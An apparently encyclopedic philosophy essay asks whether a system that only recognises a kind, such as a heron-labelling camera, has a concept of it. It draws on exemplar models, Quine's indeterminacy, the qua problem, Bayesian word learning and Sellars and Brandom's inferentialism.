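# Ostensive and Conceptual Representation: Can a System Represent a Kind Without Inference, and Do Artificial Systems Have Concepts?

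## What is the difference between recognising a kind and having a concept of it?

In philosophy and cognitive science, a concept is an element of thought. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying. People can use most everyday concepts both to recognise things and to reason about them. But a person, an animal or a machine can learn from examples to pick out the members of a category and still be unable to conclude anything from the fact that a thing belongs to it. Researchers disagree about whether such a system has a concept of the category, and some doubt that it represents the category at all.

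Three invented cases show what is in dispute. In the first, a camera by a river runs software trained on photographs, which outputs the word "heron" when a heron comes into view and does nothing else. In the second, a birdwatcher sees the same heron and concludes that it is a bird, that it lays eggs and that it is not a fish. In the third, a reader has never seen a heron, or even a picture of one, but has read a good deal about them. She can draw the same conclusions as the birdwatcher, but she might well walk past a heron without recognising it.

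### The basic terms

A kind is a category, such as herons or gold, whose members share properties, and an instance is a single member of a kind. A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. A puddle can be a sign of rain, but it doesn't represent rain, because a puddle made with a hose is not an error. Ostension is showing or pointing to an instance, as when a parent points at a heron and says "heron".

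The inferential role of a representation is the set of inferences in which it serves as a premise or a conclusion. The representation of herons is a premise in "It is a heron, so it is a bird" and a conclusion in "It has a long neck and a dagger-like bill, so it is a heron." A person doesn't have to make these inferences every time she uses the representation. Laurence and Margolis (1999) point out in *Concepts and Cognitive Science* that someone can think of a thing as red without thinking of it as coloured, as long as she is disposed to infer that it is coloured from its being red.

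An ostensive representation of a kind consists only of stored examples, or of a capacity, learned from examples, to pick out members. A conceptual representation of a kind also takes part in inferences to and from other representations. These are working terms. The literature draws much the same contrast under other names, which carry different assumptions. A philosopher who speaks of a "recognitional concept" (one that a person has partly by being able to recognise its instances) has granted that it is a concept. The terms "perceptual category" and "non-conceptual" content leave that open. "Reliable differential response" leaves open even whether the system represents anything.

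The word "concept" has no settled use across disciplines. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reserves it for a mental representation that can be used, and recombined with others, in deliberate conscious thought. On that usage, the birdwatcher's belief that herons lay eggs belongs to the information her concept gives her access to, not to the concept itself. The encyclopedia, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, calls that information a conception. Researchers who study animals often require only behaviour that generalises across a category. Some philosophers take a concept to be an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the example of the concept of a cat, which might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. If the concept of a heron is the same kind of ability, the camera has at most the part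 that involves telling herons from other things, while the reader has the part that involves drawing inferences about them.

### Representing a kind by showing a piece of it

The purest case of representing by exhibiting is a paint shop's sample card, whose patch of blue represents the colour by having it. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman called this relation exemplification, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics* (2005) quotes his formula for it, "possession plus reference". A blue car also possesses the colour, but it doesn't refer to it, because nobody is using the car as a sample.

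A sample refers to only some of its properties. A tailor's swatch has a colour, a texture, a size and a shape, but it refers only to the colour and the texture, because those are the features that matter in the system tailors and their customers use. Elgin (2011), in *Making Manifest*, describes a double reference, in which the swatch refers directly to a property it has and, through that property, to everything else that has it. This second step lets one instance represent a whole kind.

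Elgin's example of a naturalist in the woods who points out a plant as an example of poison ivy is closer to the heron. The plant already had shiny leaves, but it becomes a symbol only when he points to it. His companions may still wonder how closely another plant has to match, or whether the size of the leaves matters. Wittgenstein raised this kind of doubt about defining words by pointing. Experts can face it too, as when a mining inspector who bottles air from a shaft has to decide whether the sample is typical of the whole mine or only of that depth.

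Less of this carries over to the camera than one might expect. Exemplification requires a symbol to be an instance of what it exemplifies, and nothing inside the camera is a heron. Its training photographs were not herons either, but they shared a look with herons, so if they were samples of anything, they were samples of that look. The camera also has no naturalist inside it to direct attention to the right features. Training determines which features affect the output, but whether that amounts to reference is a further question. Textor (2008) finds several flaws in Goodman's account and proposes a replacement that starts from Paul Grice's work on how people communicate with an audience. If samples depend on someone communicating something, the camera's inner states are not samples.

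According to the University of Arizona, the philosopher Keith Lehrer argues that reflection can turn an experience into something like a mental sample, which then serves as a vehicle of representation. But the camera does not reflect on anything. An ostensive representation, in the sense given earlier, therefore requires less than an exemplar does, and may be only a trained capacity to sort.

### Three questions about the camera

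People who argue over whether the camera "knows what a heron is" are often asking different questions. They may mean whether its inner state represents anything, whether that state represents the kind rather than just how herons look, or whether that state is a concept. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next.

A camera that labels birds outputs "heron" when it films a plastic decoy, and its owner calls this a mistake. The word means heron to him because he speaks English, but that doesn't settle what the state inside the machine represents. The fact that the camera picks out herons doesn't settle it either, because "pick out" is ambiguous, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns. In one sense, a concept picks out whatever it refers to. In another, a thinker picks things out by categorising them, and can categorise them wrongly. Sorting things into piles is evidence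 of categorising, but to call a particular sorting a mistake, we need a fact about what the state refers to, and the sorting alone does not establish that fact.

Suppose the camera's state does represent something. If it represents herons, the camera was wrong about the decoy, but if it represents a certain grey, long-necked appearance, the camera was right. Children can distinguish a kind from its appearance. In work by the psychologist Frank Keil, which the same encyclopedia reports, children reliably judge that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat. A system that tracked only appearance would have to call it a cat.

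In *Having Concepts*, Fodor imagines someone who has the concept of a barker, a thing that barks, but no concept of a dog. If dogs bark and nothing else does, he will sort dogs from everything else without error. To find out what he is sorting by, we have to ask how he would sort a silent dog, or a barking thing that was not a dog. A decoy tests the camera in the same way. Fodor thinks that even a full set of such tests would fall short, because every possible triangle is a closed figure with three sides, and vice versa. Someone who counts angles and someone who counts sides will agree on every shape, actual or imaginary, but may be using different concepts. He concludes that sorting shows possession of a concept only if it is sorting *according to* that concept, which presupposes that the sorter has it. It would therefore be circular to define having a concept as being able to sort according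 to it.

The circle is a serious problem for defining concepts by sorting, but less of one for finding out whether a camera tracks herons or heron-shaped outlines. A decoy has the outline without being a heron, so an engineer can learn a lot about which of the two drives the output by testing the camera with a few decoys.

Whether the state is a concept is a separate question. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a hearer can do this without any representation of /r/ that could figure in her deliberate thinking. She represents a category without having, or at least without needing, a concept of it. If that is right, the camera could represent herons, and represent them as a kind, and still lack the concept. Philosophers who tie concepts to inference would expect this; Robert Brandom makes the point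 with a parrot that squawks "red" at red things. The reader, by contrast, would fail every test of recognition, but it would be odd to conclude that she has no idea what a heron is.

### What the rest of the system does with the state

Critics of the camera often say that its state has no inferential role. That phrase can describe several situations, which differ in how much the rest of the system uses the state.

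The original camera outputs the label "heron", and none of its other components responds to it. Suppose a fish farmer connects the same camera to a sprinkler, so that the state for "heron" turns on the water and scares the bird away from his pond. The state now has a single, fixed use. The birdwatcher can use her state in any number of ways. She can count the heron, warn the farmer, wonder whether a pair is nesting nearby, or suppose there were no herons on this river and work out what would follow for the fish.

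Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, similarly describes much of the human mind as a collection of special-purpose systems, for instance for guiding movement or planning routes, each relying on assumptions that suit its job. Conceptual reasoning can go beyond those assumptions. For Shea, a concept gives access to many sorts of stored information and can also serve as a component in reasoning. The farmer's sprinkler is set up on the assumption that whatever triggers the state is a danger to fish, so it will keep spraying a plastic decoy. The birdwatcher notices that the bird is plastic and concludes that the fish are safe.

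The original camera's state has "no inferential role" in the sense that it makes no difference to anything else in the system. That is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to doubt that the state represents anything *for the camera*. Theories such as Millikan's, which derive what a concept refers to from the behaviour it guides, have little basis for saying what the state refers to. Theories that appeal to a privileged informational connection between a concept and things in the world might find such a connection here. The sprinkler's state does have an effect, but it has no inferential role in the sense that it never serves as a premise, that is, it does not combine with another state to yield a conclusion that neither would yield alone.

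It is false of the birdwatcher, unless the speaker is making the more theoretical claim that none of her inferences is *essential* to her concept. Jerry Fodor held a view of this kind, called atomism. As Stainton and Viger (2000) report it, the conditions for having one concept never include having any other. An atomist can agree that the birdwatcher reasons about herons, and denies only that any of this reasoning makes her concept the concept of a heron.

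The line between a fixed use and an open one is not sharp. A farmer could add an alarm to his system, then a counter, then a text message to his neighbour, but adding outputs one at a time does not obviously bring the system any closer to the birdwatcher. A better test is whether the state can combine with other states in ways that nobody specifically provided for.

### What makes it that concept, and what it takes to have it

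Atomism also brings out the distinction between individuating a concept and possessing one. To individuate a concept is to say what makes it that concept rather than another, while the conditions for possessing it are what a thinker must be able to do, or what state she must be in, to have it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* treats these as separate tasks for a theory of concepts, and separates both from explaining how people acquire concepts and how they categorise things.

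The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, as quoted in Margolis and Laurence's *The Ontology of Concepts* (2007), holds that two concepts are distinct if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. Suppose the birdwatcher knows grey herons by sight and has also read papers about *Ardea cinerea*, without realising that this is the scientific name of the same bird. She would learn something from being told that grey herons are *Ardea cinerea*, but nothing from being told that grey herons are grey herons. By Peacocke's test, she therefore has two concepts of one kind. The test does not specify what anyone must be able to do to have either concept.

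The two tasks may still be connected. Peacocke himself holds that a concept's possession condition individuates it. He sees an advantage in this view, which is that it allows for concepts whose possession conditions no thinker will ever meet, perhaps because the sun will have destroyed human life first. Margolis and Laurence, who think that concepts are mental representations, can reply that some types of representation never occur in anybody's mind. Chrisley (1996), in *Individuating Concepts*, asks which of the two accounts should come first, and notes that the classical answer starts by individuating a concept by what it is a concept *of*.

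Fodor argues that we should not assume that one account will explain both what a concept means and what it takes to have it. The inferential role of "and" concerns which arguments are valid, and validity does not depend on anyone's state of mind, whereas having the concept does. The rule that "p and q" is true just when p is true and q is true can explain what "and" means, but a learner could not acquire the concept by grasping this rule, because grasping it already requires the concept. Fodor proposes that having the concept of a dog is being able to think about dogs as such. In *Fodor on Concept Possession*, McGinn objects that this still makes a concept an ability, when concepts are more basic than any ability, including the ability to think.

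Given this distinction, a theory of what individuates the concept of a heron does not settle whether the reader or the camera has it. Even if inferences make the concept what it is, it does not follow that the reader has it in full and the camera cannot have it at all, because the theory leaves open how many of those inferences a thinker must command and whether she must also be able to recognise the bird. Fodor notes a similar uncertainty about colour: if sorting red things is part of having the concept of red, colour-blind people may lack it, and perhaps there is no fact of the matter. If atomism is true and no inference is essential, it still does not follow that the camera has the concept. An atomist who accepts Fodor's account of possession requires a thinker who can think about herons, and there is no sign that a camera that only outputs a word can do that.

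## How can examples represent a kind, and do they settle which one?

A system can sort new things using only a store of examples and a way to measure how much a new thing resembles each of them. The psychologists Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer built the exemplar model of categorisation on this idea in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky generalised the model in the 1980s. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho describe it in *Categorization and Concepts* as an extreme view, on which a person's concept is just the set of examples she has met.

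### Sorting by stored examples

In Nosofsky's version, each item is a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as size or colour. The similarity of two items is exp(−c·d), where d is the distance between them and c is a number that sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Identical items have a similarity of 1, and similarity approaches 0 as distance increases. The model calculates the probability that a new item belongs to category A by dividing the item's summed similarity to all stored members of A by its summed similarity to all the stored examples.

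Suppose a camera measures only the length of a bird's neck, on an arbitrary scale, and has stored two gulls, at 1 and 2, and two herons, at 6 and 7. A new bird scores 3, and c is 1. Its summed similarity to the gulls is e⁻² + e⁻¹, which is 0.135 + 0.368 = 0.503. Its summed similarity to the herons is e⁻³ + e⁻⁴, which is 0.050 + 0.018 = 0.068. The probability that it is a gull is therefore 0.503 / 0.571, or about 0.88, even though the camera contains no rule that gulls have short necks.

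People seem to sort things by their resemblance to remembered examples at least some of the time. Goldstone and colleagues report that doctors diagnose a skin disorder more easily when it looks like a case they have seen before, even if the resemblance lies in features they know to be irrelevant. An exemplar model, which stores examples, can also explain a classic experiment by Michael Posner and Steven Keele that seemed to favour the view that people store an average, or prototype. They trained people on patterns of nine dots, each a distortion of a prototype the learners never saw. The learners later sorted the unseen prototypes better than they sorted new distortions. The model can produce this result without storing an average, because the prototype lies close to many remembered distortions at once.

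How the model classifies a new item depends on both the stored examples and the weight given to each dimension. Suppose the camera has stored one heron, which is grey with a long neck, and one gull, which is white with a short neck. It now films a pigeon, which is grey with a short neck. Assume that each feature either matches or differs by 1, and that c is 4. If colour gets four-fifths of the weight, the model classifies the pigeon as a heron with probability 0.92. If the neck gets four-fifths instead, the probability is 0.08. The stored examples are the same in both cases, which supports a warning from Goldstone and colleagues that a representation determines little without the process that uses it.

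The model outputs a label with a probability attached and draws no conclusions from the label. An engineer could store "lays eggs" with each example and have the model predict it for new birds by the same sum, but the model would predict it directly from the bird's looks, without using the label "heron" as a premise. The model also has to choose among the labels it has. If the camera with the four stored birds films a drainpipe that scores 100 for neck length, it will label the drainpipe a heron with a probability of more than 0.99, because the drainpipe is very unlike a heron but even less like a gull. A modeller can add a threshold below which the camera gives no answer, but the examples don't determine where to set it.

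### What examples leave open

Suppose a teacher has sorted four of ten objects into herons and other things. Each of the remaining six could go either way, so 2⁶ = 64 groupings still fit the teacher's sorting. Each unsorted object is a heron in exactly 32 of them. A learner with no reason to prefer some groupings to others has therefore learned nothing about the fifth object from the first four. If the teacher sorted five more objects, only two groupings would remain, but the learner would still have even odds on the last object.

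Ludwig Wittgenstein described a version of this difficulty for ostensive definitions, which explain a word by pointing at an example. A teacher points at a brown patch and says, "That is called 'sepia'." This helps a learner who already knows that "sepia" is a colour word, but one who doesn't might take it to name the shape or the material. Wittgenstein concluded that a person must already know something, or be able to do something, before she can ask what a thing is called. He left open what that is. It might be knowledge about colours, such as that a patch can't be sepia and green all over, or it might only be a trained habit of attending to colour.

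W. V. Quine raised a deeper doubt in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is working on a language that no one has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai." The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might instead apply to undetached rabbit parts, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. He can test whether it applies to animals in general by pointing at a goat, asking "Gavagai?", and seeing whether the speaker agrees. But he can't use pointing to tell whether it applies to rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, because whenever he points at one he also points at the other. He could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he would first have to translate the words for "same" and "one", and Quine thought those could also be translated in more than one way.

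More examples can resolve only one of these two difficulties, the uncertainty about how wide the category is. A camera with enough photographs of herons, ducks and gulls can learn to apply its label to herons alone. But it would sort any set of photographs the same way whether the label meant herons or undetached heron parts. Fodor's example of triangles raises the same problem for sorting in general, because every triangle is also a closed three-sided figure.

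### Pointing at a heron as a heron

Philosophers who study how words refer call a related difficulty the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam had argued that a speaker can name a kind through contact with a sample, even if she knows little about the kind or is badly wrong about it. But a sample of one kind is usually a sample of many. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, quotes Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny's example of an echidna, which is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. Someone who points at a heron and names "that kind of thing" may have named herons, birds or grey things. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, notes that Sterelny, in his original version of the problem, also asked what makes the speaker name a property rather than an individual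 and, if she names an individual, what makes it a whole cat rather than the cat minus its hair.

A common answer is to add a description. If the speaker intends to name a species of animal, greyness is no longer a candidate. Kripke's own example raises a problem for this hybrid view, which is part causal and part descriptive. Kripke was inclined to say that if cats turned out to be demons, then cats would not be animals. But if "cat" had been introduced for a species of animal, we would have to say in that case that there are no cats. Reinikainen argues that the view also leads to a regress. The speaker needs the term "animal species" to name cats, so something must already have fixed what that term refers to, and on the hybrid view that would take a further description. He also points out that children learn "dog" before "animal", which would be surprising if naming dogs depended on a term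 for the wider kind.

Max Deutsch tries to do without the description. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, the liquid breaks it because it is hot, not because it is acidic, and nobody finds it puzzling which property is responsible. In the same way, Deutsch says, Adam utters "I dub this an 'elephant'" because the thing in front of him is an elephant, not because it is loud. Papic replies that effects rarely depend on a single property. The beaker would also have survived if its glass had been thicker. Adam would have said nothing if the elephant had been microscopic, or on the other side of the globe, or if he had not intended to name anything. It doesn't matter if a breakage has several causes, but a word with several referents is indeterminate. Her objection seems to me to work against using causal relevance alone, which is all Deutsch offers.

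Reinikainen proposes that the way a thing's properties explain one another helps settle which kind a word refers to. He takes being a cat to consist mainly in having a certain genome and ancestry, and this explains most of what a speaker can see of the animal, such as its whiskers and its hunting. The whiskers don't explain why it is a cat, and being a mammal explains much less of what she sees. So "cat" refers to cats, whatever she believes about them. To name animals in general, she would have to apply the word to several species, so that being an animal best explained the features she saw.

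This account handles wider kinds well but has trouble with narrower ones. Being a Dalmatian explains everything about a Dalmatian that being a dog explains, and also explains the spots. If a word names the kind that best explains the visible features, a speaker who introduces "dog" with one Dalmatian has named Dalmatians. If a kind only has to explain the vast majority of those features, as Reinikainen allows, both kinds qualify, and it is again indeterminate which one the word names. He also concedes that his account does not explain why a speaker names cats rather than brief stages of cats.

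### Quine's spacing of qualities

A learner needs some reason to favor some of the 64 groupings over others, and the simplest candidate is a sense of which things are alike. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, credits people with an "innate flair" for natural kinds. The article *Natural kind* quotes his example, in which an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine argues that without some such "prior spacing of qualities", no creature could form a habit, since all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different.

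The spacing also helps with a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds first examined later to be green, not blue. According to Quine, green things are similar to one another in a way that grue things are not.

An exemplar model has a spacing of this kind in its distances and weights, so a sorting camera could have everything Quine's proposal requires. But similarity is a matter of degree. A single heron is similar to other herons, somewhat less similar to storks, and less again to sparrows. The spacing determines which groupings are reasonable, but not how broad a kind the heron represents.

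### How a few examples can narrow the choice

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, propose an account of how learners choose the width. Their learner starts with a set of hypotheses about what a new word applies to, each with a prior probability, and revises these probabilities as examples come in. The learner assumes that the examples are a random sample of the things the word applies to. If the word applies to a set h with |h| members, each member has a 1/|h| chance of being drawn, so a particular series of n examples has probability 1/|h|ⁿ. The probability of h after n examples is therefore proportional to its prior divided by |h|ⁿ if h contains them all, and zero otherwise. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

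Suppose a nature reserve has 1,000 birds, including 100 herons, of which 10 are grey herons. A visitor hears a warden call one grey heron a "fep", and later hears him use the word for two more grey herons. The table gives the probability that "feps" means "grey herons", "herons" or "birds", first with equal priors and then with a prior twenty times higher for "herons" than for either of the others.

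| Priors | Grey herons seen | "Fep" means grey herons | "Fep" means herons | "Fep" means birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Equal | 3 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| "Herons" favoured 20 to 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.003 |
| "Herons" favoured 20 to 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.000001 |

The later examples rule out none of the meanings, since three grey herons are also three herons and three birds. They still support the narrowest meaning, because seeing only grey herons would be an odd coincidence if the word covered every heron. To decide whether a purple heron is a fep, the visitor adds up the probabilities of all the meanings that include it. With the uneven priors, this total falls from about 0.67 after one example to 0.02 after three. If the warden had called a purple heron a fep too, that example would have ruled out the narrowest meaning.

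The size principle depends on how the examples are sampled. If the warden works at a pond where only grey herons nest, three grey herons are no coincidence, and the visitor's confidence is misplaced. The principle also needs something else to supply a short list of possible meanings. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every possible set of objects had the same prior probability, the best hypothesis would always be the set of examples already seen, and the learner would never generalise.

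### The experiments with Mr. Frog

To test the account, Xu and Tenenbaum taught invented words to 22 adults, who were asked to help a puppet that spoke another language pick out objects such as "feps". The adults saw photographs of one or three labelled examples, then chose the others from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The three examples might be three Dalmatians, three different kinds of dog, or three different kinds of animal.

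The researchers then ran a version with toys for 36 children aged three and four. The children's choices followed the same broad pattern but were noisier, and the result was confounded because children who saw three objects also heard the word three times as often as those who saw one. In a further experiment with another 36 children, the experimenter labelled the single object three times and each of the three objects once. She also asked about ten test objects one by one, instead of letting the children choose from 24, and replaced the Dalmatians with terriers. The table gives the percentage of matching test objects that adults and the children in this last experiment accepted, averaged over the animals, vegetables and vehicles.

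| Examples | Adults: same everyday kind (other dogs) | Adults: same broad kind (other animals) | Children: same everyday kind | Children: same broad kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76 | 9 | 40 | 17 |
| Three of one narrow kind (Dalmatians for adults, terriers for children) | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Three of one everyday kind (dogs) | 91 | 4 | 75 | 8 |
| Three of one broad kind (animals) | 91 | 87 | 88 | 62 |

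The size principle predicts the fall seen in adults (from 76 to 16 per cent) and in children (from 40 to 6). A learner who only eliminates hypotheses has no reason to change her mind, because two more Dalmatians or terriers are consistent with every hypothesis the first one left open. A simple associative learner has no reason to either, since every Dalmatian strengthens the word's link to dogs as much as its link to Dalmatians. Repetition can't explain the children's result, because the last experiment equalised how often they heard the word.

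Xu and Tenenbaum also compared the adults' choices with a computer model. They grouped the objects into a tree using the adults' similarity ratings, treated each cluster as a hypothesis, and gave higher priors to clusters that stood apart from their neighbours. The model's predictions correlated with the adults' choices at 0.89, and at 0.99 once they added a preference for everyday kinds such as dogs. Without the size principle, the model behaved much like one that averages similarity to stored examples. Its generalization was sensibly graded after one example but remained too broad after three Dalmatians.

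The 0.99 should be read with some caution. The adults rated similarity after the word-learning task, and the researchers told them to base the ratings on whatever had mattered to them in that task, so the tree is not independent of the choices it helps to predict. The adults also saw all the single examples before any of the sets of three, so some of the narrowing might come from the contrast between them. That contrast can't explain the children's results, because each child saw only single examples or only sets of three. The exemplar models in the comparison were also simple, without the adjustable weights of Nosofsky's.

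### Whether the constraints bring inference in by the back door

If learners need all this to get from examples to a kind, perhaps an ostensive representation is never purely ostensive. The word "inference" in the Bayesian account doesn't support this, because it refers to how Xu and Tenenbaum's learner works out from examples what "fep" applies to. For the representation of feps to have an inferential role, the learner would also have to conclude something from a thing's being a fep, and neither the model nor the experiments require that. Xu and Tenenbaum say they address only which things a word refers to, and that other aspects of its meaning, such as its relation to other concepts, may be harder to learn from a few examples.

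The size principle does not need a learner who weighs hypotheses. Xu and Tenenbaum present their theory as an account of what learners compute, not of the psychological process, and they accept that an associative network could include a version of the principle if its learning rates varied with how specific a feature is. The link from "fep" to Dalmatian features could then grow faster than the link to dog features, which would be a bias in similarity.

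The tree of hypotheses places Dalmatians within dogs and dogs within animals, which makes it look more like a body of knowledge. Someone who grasped that arrangement could reason from "it is a Dalmatian" to "it is a dog", but a small region of similarity can lie inside a larger one without the learner ever drawing that conclusion. Xu and Tenenbaum acknowledge that the children may have matched the words to broad and narrow regions of perceptual space, and they did not test whether the children understood that one class included another.

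But similarity can depend on theory. Quine distinguished our innate sense of similarity from a later, scientific one. In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Quine on evolving similarity*, he says that things are similar in the scientific sense to the extent that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine revealed by science". Whales look like fish, and Goldstone and colleagues note that people credit them with many of the features of fish but still class them as mammals. A camera could learn to class whales as mammals from enough labelled photographs, but the people who wrote the labels would have done the biological reasoning, and the camera would have only the results.

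Some ways of learning from examples do require inference. In an experiment by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett that Xu and Tenenbaum describe, an adult asked children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one", when one tray was blue and the other olive green. Many children worked out that "chromium" meant the olive colour, which required using what they knew about "blue" as a premise. The description in the hybrid answer to the qua problem similarly involves inference, since a speaker who introduces "heron" for a species of animal is committed to concluding that any heron is an animal. Wittgenstein's learner may or may not need inference. If she only needs to attend to colour, giving more weight to one dimension of an exemplar model would be enough.

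Undetached parts are the hardest case for a bias in similarity. Developmental psychologists have proposed that children assume a new word applies to a whole object, and Xu and Tenenbaum count this among the constraints that rule out "undetached dog parts". But two systems that respond to the same scenes sort them the same way, whether we take their labels to mean "heron" or "undetached heron part". They could differ in how they count, since a pond with one heron contains many heron parts, although Quine would say that we could reinterpret the counting too. Still, a system that counts herons at least uses its representation for something besides sorting, and the camera that only outputs a label gives us no such use to interpret.

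## Why do some philosophers hold that sorting without inference is not a concept?

The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom would deny that the camera has a concept of herons, because it does nothing with its label except output it. As inferentialists, they hold that a concept's content consists wholly or mainly in its role in inference. Sellars developed the view from the 1950s onwards, and Brandom later built a general theory of meaning on it. Brandom's *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* identifies a concept's content with its role in reasoning.

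### Iron, parrots and observers

Learning anything by looking requires responding differently to different things, but a lump of iron does this without knowing anything. It rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so in a thin sense it sorts them into two kinds. A thermostat sorts temperatures in the same sense when it turns on the furnace at 60 degrees. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, calls any such tendency a reliable differential responsive disposition.

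Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" in just the circumstances in which a human observer would say it. The example is meant to rule out the possibility that the iron lacks a concept only because its response is so crude. The parrot is as accurate as the observer, yet the noise means nothing to it. The noise may mean something to the people in the room, who can draw conclusions from it as they would from a gauge.

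In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom follows Sellars in holding that the observer differs from the parrot because she knows how "That's red" is connected to other claims. She treats it as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" and as ruling out "That's green". She doesn't have to be able to state these connections, as long as she can tell in practice which inferences are good. Brandom calls it easy but uninformative to say instead that the observer is aware of the colour and the parrot isn't, since "awareness" here is only another word for the understanding that needs explaining.

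The examples of the iron and the parrot strongly support the claim that reliable sorting is not enough for a concept. They don't by themselves show that inference is what is missing, but Brandom proposes it as the best account of the difference. If he is right, nobody can have just one concept, because having a concept means mastering some of its connections to others. A camera that labels a thousand species would be no closer to having a concept than a camera that labels one, if its labels had no inferential connections to each other.

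The birdwatcher usually identifies a heron by looking, without inference. Brandom accepts this, and distinguishes how a judgement comes about from what gives it its content. Her judgement comes straight from perception, but it counts as a judgement about herons only because she can reason from it.

### John in the tie shop

Sellars had a more specific reason for thinking that a correct response isn't enough. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he describes John, who works in a tie shop. When the shop installs electric lights, John starts calling some blue ties green. He eventually learns to say "It looks green" instead, which expresses the same response to the tie without endorsing the claim that it is green.

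To do this, John has to know that electric light is bad for judging colours and that daylight is good. Sellars concludes that saying "This is green" to green things in good light doesn't amount to having the concept of green, because the speaker must also know that the light is good. Having the concept takes what he calls "a whole battery of concepts".

In fog, a birdwatcher says that something looks like a heron and waits for a better view. A camera that identifies herons by a score threshold might also give no answer in fog, but only because the score is too low. It doesn't treat the fog as a reason for doubt. It would still give a high score to a plastic decoy in bright sunshine.

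Sellars saw that this could seem circular. If John needs to notice colours to find out which light is good, he seems to need colour concepts before he can acquire any. Sellars replies that a learner first picks up separate habits of response over a long period, and that each becomes a concept only when enough of the others are in place. This avoids the circle but leaves it unclear when a habit becomes a concept.

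### What follows from "It is a heron"

The inference from "It is a heron" to "It is a bird" is good because of what "heron" and "bird" mean. Sellars called such inferences material. Brandom's examples are concluding that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh because Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, and expecting thunder after seeing lightning. Anyone who understands the words can make these inferences without having studied logic.

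A logician might object that the birdwatcher has left out a premise, "If it is a heron, it is a bird", and that her inference is good only because adding this premise makes it valid by its logical form. Brandom asks what the extra premise explains, when the only sign that she accepts it is that she treats the original inference as good. There is also a regress, which Lewis Carroll described in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. If the step from "heron" to "bird" needs a premise that the step is allowed, then the step from both premises to "bird" seems to need another, and so on, so at some point a thinker has to draw the conclusion without adding a premise.

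Brandom explains logical form in terms of material inference instead. An inference is good because of its logical form if it stays good however we replace its non-logical words. "It is grey and it is wading, so it is wading" passes this test. "It is a heron, so it is a bird" fails, because replacing "heron" with "trout" makes it a bad inference.

Some material inferences hold only in favourable circumstances. "It is a heron, so it can fly" is still good if it is raining, but not if the bird has a broken wing. According to Brandom's *Reasoning and Representing* (2025), Sellars thought that meaning also depends on which changes in circumstances would make an inference fail. The farmer who knows that a broken wing makes a difference therefore understands more about "heron" than one who has only memorised that herons fly.

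### Commitment and entitlement

Brandom describes reasoning in terms of how people hold one another to what they say. When the birdwatcher says "That's a heron", she commits herself to its being a heron, and so also to its being a bird, even if that doesn't cross her mind. She is entitled to the claim by default, but can lose that entitlement if someone gives a good reason against it. Suppose her companion points out that the bird hasn't moved for an hour and has a screw through its foot, which suggests it is a decoy. She is then no longer entitled to the claim, but she is still committed to it until she takes it back. If the bird then swallows a frog, she can answer the challenge and regain her entitlement.

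Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "It is a heron" and "It is a trout". An engineer could make the camera choose a single label for each animal, which would resemble incompatibility, but "heron" would then exclude "bird" as well as "trout". The birdwatcher knows that a heron is a bird and cannot be a trout.

Implication works in a similar way. Some premises imply a conclusion if nobody could be entitled to accept all the premises and reject the conclusion. This definition is meant to fit an argument by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Suppose the birdwatcher accepts that the thing in the pond is a heron, and that if it is a heron, it is alive. These premises imply that it is alive. But if she then sees that it is made of plastic, she should give up the claim that it is a heron. Because of the implication, she can't keep both premises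 and deny the conclusion, but she still has to decide what to give up. A camera that printed "alive" every time it had printed "heron" would follow the implication without doing this part of reasoning.

### Into language, through it and out again

Sellars compared using a language to playing a game, and distinguished three kinds of transition that players make. Language-entry transitions go from perception to a thought or statement, as when the birdwatcher sees the bird and thinks "There's a heron." Transitions within language go from one thought or statement to another, as when she goes from "There's a heron" to "The fish are in danger." Language-exit transitions go from a thought to an action, as when she decides to clap her hands and then claps them.

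The farmer's sprinkler goes from detection to action without inference. The reader who has never seen a heron can reason about herons and act on her conclusions, but she can't recognise one. Brandom, echoing Kant, says that entry moves into language, such as recognising a heron, are blind without inferences within language, and that those inferences are empty without entry moves.

Brandom's account treats the reader and the camera differently, though each might seem to have half of a concept. He allows for concepts that people can apply only by inference, as long as some of their other concepts have a use in observation. The reader can recognise water, frogs and the colour grey, so her thoughts about herons are connected to things she can observe. Sellars also held that a concept of this kind can later acquire a use in observation. With some practice on photographs, the reader could learn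 to recognise herons by sight. The camera has had far more practice than she would need, and it still can't draw inferences.

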